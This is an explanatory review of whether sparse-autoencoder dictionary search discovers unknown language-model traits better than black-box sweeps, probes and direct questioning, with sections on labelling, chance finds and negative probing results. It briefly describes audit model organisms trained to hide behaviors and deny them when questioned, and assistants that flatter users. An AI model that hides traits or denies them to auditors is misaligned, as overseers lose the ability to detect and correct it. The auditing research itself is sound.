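# Does unsupervised dictionary search find unknown model traits better than simple baselines?

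## What dictionary search is and what it competes with

Dictionary search looks for patterns in a language model's behavior without naming them beforehand. It uses a sparse dictionary, a tool that splits the model's internal numbers into thousands of separate features, most of them with a short label such as "compliments" or "legal citations". A researcher ranks all the features by some criterion, reads the top labels and guesses what the model tends to do. Auditors hope to use it to find unwanted traits (stable tendencies such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests). Prepared tests cover only the traits somebody thought to include, and dictionary search is supposed to help find the rest. Researchers disagree about whether it does this better than simpler methods, some of which need only a chat window.

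### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For every token, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. In GPT-3, this list has 12,288 entries. The list holds much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but an entry seldom has a single meaning. In one small model, researchers found an entry that had high values on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the list has entries, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, which is a pattern across many entries.

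A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the commonest kind of sparse dictionary, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train to find those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $d$ entries, into a vector $z$ with $n$ entries. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the original form:

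$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The $W$ terms are matrices of weights, the $b$ terms are offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature. A feature fires when its entry is above zero, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus an L1 penalty. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in $z$, multiplied by a chosen constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most features to zero on any given token.

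Autoencoders are classically used for compression, but here the number of features $n$ is larger than $d$, often many times larger. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*. A body of text touches on a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence touches on very few, so the dictionary has many features and only a handful can be active at a time. Without that restriction, a network this wide could copy its input.

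The L1 penalty has a drawback, which is that it also shrinks the values of features that ought to fire. Setting $\lambda$ takes trial and error as well. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, dropped the penalty and used a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Later variants relax the fixed count. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes BatchTopK, which spreads a budget of active features over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns the thresholds at which features fire. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models.

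The training loss rewards reconstructing the model's activations accurately with few active features. It does not directly reward features that people can understand, though researchers hope training will produce them. The reconstruction also loses a good deal of information. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A search of those features will miss any trait whose trace lies in the lost information.

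Other traits may be in the dictionary but spread across several features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe splitting, in which several features share one concept, and absorption, in which a specialized feature fires instead of a broader one in cases where both apply. If a dictionary has one feature for flattery and another for praise of poems, the flattery feature may stay at zero on flattering text about a poem. A feature at zero is therefore poor evidence that its concept is absent, and a single trait may appear in the ranking as a dozen small differences, none of them near the top.

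### How features get their labels

Training a dictionary produces features as directions without labels. Dictionaries have tens of thousands or millions of features, so language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave 40 of the passages where it fired to an explainer model, which wrote a short label. They then tested the labels with a scorer model. In the detection test, the scorer receives a label and a set of other passages, and picks out the passages on which the feature fires. In the finer fuzzing test, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the words on which the feature fires. They put the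 cost of writing the labels at 200 dollars per million features.

The label depends on which passages the explainer model receives. The model tends to write too narrow a label from only the strongest firings, and an even spread from weak to strong can make the label too broad to mean much. Some features have no passages to draw on. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired in the 10 million tokens, though that share fell to 1 percent on text closer to the dictionary's training data.

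A label is a guess, and Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should test it on unseen passages, including near misses that should not activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) assigns this testing to an agent, a language model that operates software tools. The agent drafts a label, writes positive, negative, borderline and adversarial test cases, runs them through the dictionary and revises the label, by default for up to three rounds.

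The scores themselves are unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four scoring methods while varying the text corpus, the random sample of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the label. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Under three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The experiments covered two models and roughly 250 features at a time, so the exact figures may not hold for large dictionaries. The results are still a good reason not to trust an individual label on the basis of one good score.

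### One search, step by step

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned this apparatus into a search procedure, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for comparing two models. In an example with invented numbers, a company has an old and a new version of a chat assistant and wants to know how the new one behaves differently.

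The company sends the same 1,000 prompts to both versions and stores the 2,000 answers. It runs every answer through a language model with an SAE attached and notes, for each feature, whether it fired anywhere in the answer. (Kempf and colleagues run the prompt through as well, because the same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another, but they count only firings within the answer.) Then the company subtracts, for each feature, the share of old answers in which it fired from the share of new answers. Four invented rows of the result:

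| Feature label | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of admiration | 12% | 31% | +19 points |
| Apologies | 22% | 9% | −13 points |
| Numbered lists | 48% | 54% | +6 points |
| Places in France | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

Stored labels are often vague, so a language model relabels the features with the largest differences, using passages where each feature fired and passages where it did not. Jiang and colleagues relabel the top 200. For example, "words of admiration" might become "compliments on a plan the user has described". A language model then condenses the new labels into a few plain hypotheses, such as that the new version compliments users' plans more often than the old one.

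Some of the gaps will be due to chance. With 1,000 answers from each version, a feature that truly fires in half of both sets will show a gap of at least six points, in either direction, about seven times in a thousand. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features has many chances to produce such a gap. The company therefore sends 500 new prompts to both versions and has another language model judge each pair of answers without being told which came from the new version. Suppose the judge finds complimenting in 150 of the 500 pairs and picks the new version's answer as more complimentary in 120 of those. Kempf and colleagues define frequency as the share of pairs in which the behavior appears, here 150/500 or 0.30, and accuracy as the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the expected model, here 120/150 or 0.80. A combined score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), would be 0.18.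 They keep the two numbers separate because the combined score would be 0.10 both for a behavior that appears in a tenth of the pairs with perfect accuracy and for one that appears in all of them with an accuracy of 0.55.

The SAE can be attached to a model other than the ones under study. Jiang and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues both use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as a "reader" of text that other models wrote, with a ready-made dictionary of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire. This method can be used on models whose weights are secret, but it can't find a trait that never appears in their answers. The alternative is to run a dictionary on the target model's own activations, which requires the target's weights and an SAE that fits them. Both procedures go by the same name, but evidence for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

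Ready-made dictionaries can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of Goodfire's features and suggest that the shortfall may be due to the company's removal of harmful features, which are the ones an auditor would want.

### The rival methods

Dictionary search doesn't require labelled examples of a trait or a guess about what it is, but it does require a trained and labelled dictionary. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train theirs on GPT-4.

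A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to recognize one concept. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, from an activation vector $x$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make this number high for examples of the concept and low for other examples. Training a probe for flattery requires access to the model's weights and passages labeled as flattering or not, and, most importantly, the auditor must already have thought to look for flattery.

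Direct questioning takes less work than dictionary search. The auditor asks the model whether it has any habits its developers would object to, which requires only a chat window. An auditor who already suspects a trait can also write a prompt that sets up a situation in which it would show. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models for practicing audits, includes some less obvious techniques: writing the first words of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, or giving it raw text to continue outside the chat format. The weakness of direct questioning is that a model may deny a trait, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to do so.

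A black-box sweep sends a model many varied prompts and has people or another model read the answers for patterns. Kempf and colleagues built an automated sweep for comparing two models. A language model describes the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. Software clusters similar descriptions, a language model summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis, and the pipeline discards any cluster in which fewer than 65 percent of the descriptions point to the same model. A sweep doesn't require labels, access to weights, or a prior suspicion about what to look for, but it can only find traits that the chosen prompts bring out. It is the most direct rival of dictionary search with a reader model because both start from the same answers.

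Training-data search looks for the source or signs of a trait in the data a model learned from. If an assistant flatters its users, its training examples may be full of flattery. The auditor can have a language model read samples of the data, or search it by keyword if they already suspect a particular trait. Both methods require access to the data, which outsiders usually lack. Training-data search can overlap with dictionary search, because a reader model can process training data like any other text, as Jiang and colleagues did with the training set of Tulu-3, an open model. Training-data search therefore counts as a rival only when it doesn't use a dictionary.

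The plainest white-box method, meaning one that uses the model's internals, is to subtract average activations. An auditor runs two contrasting sets of text through a model, or one set through two related models, averages the activations on each side and takes the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues compute such a vector from honest and dishonest responses, for example. The method requires weights and a contrast worth drawing, and it yields a single direction without a label, which the auditor then has to interpret, perhaps by adding it to the activations and reading what the model writes. Its relation to the dictionary is close. With bars for averages, and $e$ for the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild,

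$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = W_{\text{dec}}(\bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B) + (\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B)$$

A dictionary trained on the same activations splits the plain difference into labelled pieces and a remainder. In principle, it can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average, because when there are more features than dimensions, different mixtures of features can add up to the same vector. Experiments are needed to show whether this helps an auditor in practice.

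### Detection, discovery and counterfactual advantage

People who argue over whether SAEs "work" often conflate three questions. Can a dictionary detect a concept that somebody has already named, such as flattery? Can it discover a trait that nobody has named, so that flattery appears in the ranking without anyone searching for it? Can it discover a trait that no simpler method would have found?

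Linear probes and prompts are natural competitors to dictionary search in detection. Researchers disagree about how much poor detection results imply about discovery. For discovery, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what flattery is without knowing that a particular model flatters users.

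A method can find true traits of a model and still be unnecessary if another method would have found them with the same resources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dictionary search finds six true traits and a black-box sweep with the same resources finds seven, and that five traits appear in both sets. The counterfactual advantage of dictionary search is the number of true traits it finds that the best alternative would have missed with the same resources. If the sweep is the best alternative, that number is one. Readers can't work it out from a report that lists only the six traits dictionary search found.

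Counterfactual advantage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a real model's traits. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover only the hypotheses a method produced, not the differences it missed. Researchers get around part of this problem with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can score methods for finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an investigator agent audit them. The agent is a language model that examines another model with a set of tools and then guesses its hidden trait. They run the agent with chat alone and with chat plus one other tool, and compare the success rates to measure how much the tool adds to ordinary questioning.

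"At the same cost" is also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues compare methods by the number of tokens each uses, including those used for relabelling. The count excludes training the dictionary, which Goodfire had already done. That omission is large for a single audit but hardly matters to a laboratory that reuses one dictionary for hundreds of comparisons.

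## The argument that dictionaries should be better at discovery

Because counterfactual advantage is so hard to measure, much of the case for dictionary search rests on an argument about which tasks suit it. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva, Jon Kleinberg, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg published this argument in June 2025, a few months after Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority. Simple methods had beaten SAEs in several experiments. Peng and colleagues accept those results but think they concern a different task. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

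1. In the experiments where SAEs did badly, researchers chose a concept first and then tried to detect it in text or make a model express it.
2. In the experiments where SAEs did well, researchers didn't know the concept beforehand, and finding it was the task.
3. A dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts, which a linear probe can't do.
4. Researchers can test each candidate directly, so an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection.
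5. Therefore SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the information an SAE loses, which puts a classifier that uses its features at a disadvantage. Discovery is difficult mainly because there are endless concepts to consider, and a dictionary reduces them to a list that software can rank.

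One of their two main examples comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" fired before the model had written any of the second line, which suggested it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues point out that a feature for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

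Their other example is HypotheSAEs, a system that looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" fires more often on popular headlines. A language model can then mark every headline as surprising or not, and the researcher can compare those marks with the clicks without using the feature again. The feature could therefore be a poor detector that missed half of the surprising headlines and still have led to a correct hypothesis.

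This is a good argument, and it applies to model traits as well. But direct testing only removes false candidates. It cannot recover a true trait that is missing from the list of candidates, so the case for dictionary search depends on how complete that list is and whether other methods can produce one as good.

The contrast between failures and successes is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Peng and colleagues drew it from a handful of studies whose results they already knew, and the successes may have been compared with weaker methods. They mention no rival method for the couplet. HypotheSAEs did beat several rivals, including prompting a language model, but the same five people wrote both papers.

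The 2026 version, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes a more modest claim. Its title drops the second half of the original, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Peng and colleagues now say that SAEs may do well on known concepts too, and they cite some recent successes. They also add examples of discovery by other researchers and a section on opposing views. They report no new experiments or baselines, so the argument is no better supported than before.

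### A language model can also make a list

Probes are a weak baseline for discovery because they can't generate candidate traits. Dictionaries can, but so can a black-box sweep, and a researcher can test candidates from either in the same way. Dictionaries therefore don't have the same advantage over a sweep that they have over probes.

One commenter made a similar point in a discussion with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses but saw no clear evidence that they were better at it than black-box methods, which need less access and preparation. Marks agreed with most of the comment.

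The best reply is that a dictionary applies the same tens of thousands of features to every answer, so it can detect a habit that rises from 2 percent of answers to 4 percent. A language model that reads a few answers at a time will mostly write down what is striking in each, so it may miss a habit this rare. A dictionary trained on the target model's own activations might also detect something that the answers don't show at all. Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions that experiments have to test.

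### Traits missing from the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what share of a known set of directions an SAE recovers. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. In the more realistic of their two settings, the most common directions were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 features each and compared every true direction with the closest one in each SAE's dictionary.

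Although the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all of the recovered directions were common ones. This is a problem for discovery because the traits that nobody thought to test for are likely to include rare ones. The data were artificial, and each direction was active independently of the others, unlike concepts in text. But the same four kinds of SAE ranked in roughly the same order on a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best.

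No one knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can train the same dictionary twice from different random starting points and check whether the features match. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, often fewer than half do. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Whether a dictionary can reveal a rare trait may therefore depend partly on its random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features become more reproducible with more training data, though good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee reproducibility.

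A defender of dictionary search can answer that every method misses traits, and that this one only has to find some that the others miss. An auditor can also search several dictionaries, which takes more work, or train one on the kind of text under study. A trait that is split across several features is a less serious problem than one that is missing from the dictionary, because the language model that condenses the labels may group the related ones. That only works if enough of those features rank high enough for their labels to be passed to the model.

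### Labels and whole conversations

The language model that writes the labels may describe a new trait in familiar terms. For example, if an assistant gives in to users only after they mention a professional qualification, the relevant feature might get the label "polite agreement", which is true but leaves out the condition an auditor would care about. Peng and colleagues partly answer this objection with their definition of "unknown". Most unknown traits are familiar concepts in unexpected places, so familiar words are usually enough to describe them. The sweep has the same weakness, because it also relies on a language model to describe what it reads.

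A label can also fit the passages where a feature fires and be wrong about what the feature does in the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on two small Pythia models. The experimenters matched each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where it fired, and selected the 150 strongest matches from each of four dictionaries. Then they removed each feature's contribution and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular. This happened for 45 percent of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were about equally active. The matches were therefore informative, but the removal test did not support more than half of them, though it can miss real effects. This problem matters for searches of a target's own activations, but less so when a reader model processes text that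 another model wrote, because then the label only has to describe the text.

Features also fire on individual tokens, while many traits show over a whole conversation. Recording whether a feature fired anywhere in an answer solves the simpler cases, but it doesn't help much with a trait that consists of a relation between two things. If an assistant praises one country's policies and criticizes another's, the features for praise, criticism and both countries may all fire as often as they do in a neutral assistant, so none stands out in the ranking.

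Peng and colleagues suggest varying the input, such as the user's demographic details, and looking for any output features that change. This would catch some of these cases. For example, a researcher who swaps one country's name for another's would see praise rise and criticism fall. But the researcher has to think of varying the country, so the method still needs some of the foresight that dictionary search was supposed to make unnecessary.

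### Chance finds

Suppose two models behave identically, and a researcher compares them on all 65,536 of Goodfire's features and accepts every difference with a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5 percent of the time. The expected number of false finds is

$$65{,}536 \times 0.05 \approx 3{,}277$$

The real number would be somewhat lower, because features that hardly ever fire can't show a significant difference. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives

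$$0.05 / 65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

and keeps the probability of even one false find at or below 5 percent.

The strict threshold also removes true traits if the features are unreliable. Suppose we sample 1,000 answers from each of two models, and flattery appears in 10 percent of the old model's answers and 30 percent of the new one's. A feature that fires on every flattering answer shows a 20-point gap and passes easily. A feature that fires on only a fifth of them shows a four-point gap, from 2 to 6 percent. Its p-value is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so it fails, although a direct check for flattery would have confirmed the trait.

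Testing the top candidates on new answers, as the company with two chat assistants did, avoids most of this loss. If the researcher tests 200 candidates, the correction only covers 200 tests, and the threshold rises to 0.00025. This is the falsifiability argument in statistical form, and it deals with chance finds well, but the weak flattery feature will only be tested if it ranks among the top 200.

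Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried another correction, called knockoffs. For every feature, software generates a fake one that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. The method keeps the features that predict the outcome better than their fakes by a large enough margin. On 4,096 film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the outcome, it kept 129 of 512 features from a dictionary for Pythia-70M, at a target of at most 10 percent false finds. Failing a strict test doesn't show that a feature is noise or spurious, which is what Enkhbayar concludes about the other three quarters. The limit on false finds also depends on approximating the features with a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for numbers that are mostly zero. The search covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features,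 so it left out the rare ones.

### Trained and random dictionaries

If a dictionary with random directions did as well as a trained one, the features could hardly be a privileged list of the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations too. They froze parts of an SAE at random values, trained the rest on 500 million tokens and compared the results with a fully trained SAE. The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. These are the results for one common type, BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token:

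| What stays random | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a single fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions, with limited movement | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the detection column, guessing would score 0.50. The version with limited movement also had labels nearly as good as those of the fully trained SAE. A language model using the labels predicted where features fired with an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the standard tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks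 Reliable?* (2026), Chanin found that two metrics in SAEBench, the usual test suite, are too unreliable to use and that the others are noisy.

The version that came closest overall is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction can meet that limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, the scores for detection and editing fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

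More importantly for dictionary search, both versions with a random decoder had a trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature fires. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of the features got labels that scored above 0.7. Two other experiments suggest that random encoders are much worse. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, tested features on passages written for the name of a different feature, so lower scores were better. SAE features scored 2 to 4 percent, while random directions and ordinary neurons scored 36 to 66 percent because they were active on almost any text. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used an encoder to match corresponding entries in different databases, then replaced it with a random one of the same size (131,072 features). The random encoder did worse than the plain activations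 in every comparison.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, and in many settings the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A good label score may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has computed. That is tolerable when a reader model is used to search text, but it is a serious problem for claims about a target model's inner workings. None of these experiments used a random dictionary to look for a model trait, so they don't show how many discoveries training the dictionary adds.

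### Nanda and Marks on the probing results

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Marks argued about what the team's results imply for discovery in an exchange on X that Marks later copied to LessWrong. Nanda said that researchers had originally hoped SAEs would find "unknown unknowns", represent them crisply and, ideally, split activations completely into concepts. His team had tested the last two hopes. He said that finding unknown unknowns remained promising, though he thought it a weaker claim on its own.

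Marks didn't think the experiments had tested even that much. The team had trained classifiers on a small number of SAE features and checked whether they still worked on unfamiliar data. He thought a perfect dictionary, with every concept present and clearly separated, might still not beat an ordinary probe at this. The experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would.

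Nanda replied that several failures together had changed his mind, including absorption and missing features. The few successes, he said, seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but SAEs did much worse than probes at recognizing harmful intent. He took this to mean that the dictionary had failed to find the right concept, either because the SAEs were bad or because "harmful intent" isn't a real concept inside the model.

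Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent as people define it but not identical. A probe trained on human labels would then match those labels better than the SAE feature, but the feature would be more useful for predicting what the model does. Which explanation is right matters for discovery, because no ranking can show an auditor a feature that is missing. If the feature is only slightly off, its label would still suggest roughly what to look for, and the auditor could then test for it directly.

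## Tests on concepts named in advance

The experiment that Nanda and Marks disagreed about appeared in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether that work was producing useful results. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts, a practical task with a measurable result where SAEs might have an advantage.

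They expected SAE probes to rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany a concept in the training examples but not elsewhere. For example, if most of the harmful examples are short, a classifier may learn to recognize short prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including the direction for short prompts. A probe limited to a few SAE features seemed more likely to use concepts such as danger or violence, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

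### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, for a total of 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples from different collections formed the out-of-distribution set, whose prompts were unlike those in training. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks (additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse), and the out-of-distribution set had jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

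The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

Dictionary probes did worse than the linear probe. The best single feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts, and those with about 20 fitted the training set. But these probes lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, whereas the researchers had predicted they would lose less.

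They suspected that their SAEs did poorly because they were trained on ordinary documents rather than the model's chat answers. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped about as much as training new ones from scratch. The best single feature then came close to the linear probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, although the results were noisy. This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to add missing concepts to a dictionary by training it on the right kind of text.

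The researchers also tested how much of the problem came from information the SAE had lost. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe could use all the features at once. The AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on new prompts from the familiar sources, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. A drop of 0.048 takes the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, which means the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. The lost information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, presumably because other information could replace it on familiar ones.

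### Four explanations and a decision

Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons for the result and guess that several apply. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have helped. The SAE may have learned the right concepts but not cleanly. It may lack some of the necessary directions. Or it may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, so that a probe with few features is no more likely to use the real ones.

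Missing directions would be the worst of these for discovery. If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, features for violence or danger might still appear in the ranking and give an auditor the right idea. A dictionary that represents spurious patterns well could help, since an auditor may be looking for those patterns.

The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Their probing results alone would not have led them to do this, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and turned to other topics, including model diffing and model organisms of deception. They kept SAEs as a tool, and were especially hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures in models.

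### Across 113 datasets

The result for harmful intent might not hold for other concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, ranging from recognizing the names of basketball players to judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

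Their method measures something close to counterfactual advantage, but for detection. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. Then they added SAE probes with 16 or 128 features to the candidates and repeated the selection. The change in test score measures how much access to an SAE helps someone who already has the other methods.

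With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score went down slightly. That can happen when a probe does well on the validation data by luck. The researchers then made the tasks harder, because they thought sensible features would help most when the training data provided little information. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. Neither change gave SAEs a meaningful average advantage. They also mislabeled up to half of the training examples. This made the validation data unreliable, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

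SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight tasks with altered test data. One task was to recognize the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A search of French answers could therefore miss a pattern even when the dictionary seems to have a good feature for it.

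Better SAEs might change these results, but improvement so far has been modest. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, though the trend was not statistically significant. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), a new training objective substantially improved results on out-of-distribution data, but probes on the original activations still did better.

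### 500 concepts from the dictionary itself

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead took the 500 concepts in *AxBench* from a list of labels for SAE features of the Gemma 2 models. A language model then wrote passages that did or did not contain each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 passages per concept. The test set included difficult negatives, in which a related word had a different meaning. This choice of concepts should favor SAEs, because the dictionary has at least one feature that is supposed to match each concept.

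They also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score combined the three. These are some of the averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
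| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows in the detection column are the most relevant to dictionary search. Picking the feature whose label names the concept gives a score of 0.695. Picking the feature that best separates the training passages, whatever its label, raises the score to 0.917, which closes about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. So the dictionary usually had a good feature for the concept, but often under a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly explain the low score, and say the labels tend to describe single words and miss more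 abstract concepts. This is a problem for an auditor who reads stored labels, and a good reason to relabel the top features, as Jiang and colleagues do.

Even the better score is unimpressive, because counting words did about as well. Many of the 500 concepts were probably easy to recognize from vocabulary, so the test provides little evidence about traits that depend on tone or on the relation between a question and its answer.

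In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to improve the labels. They matched features with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches that passed several filters. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

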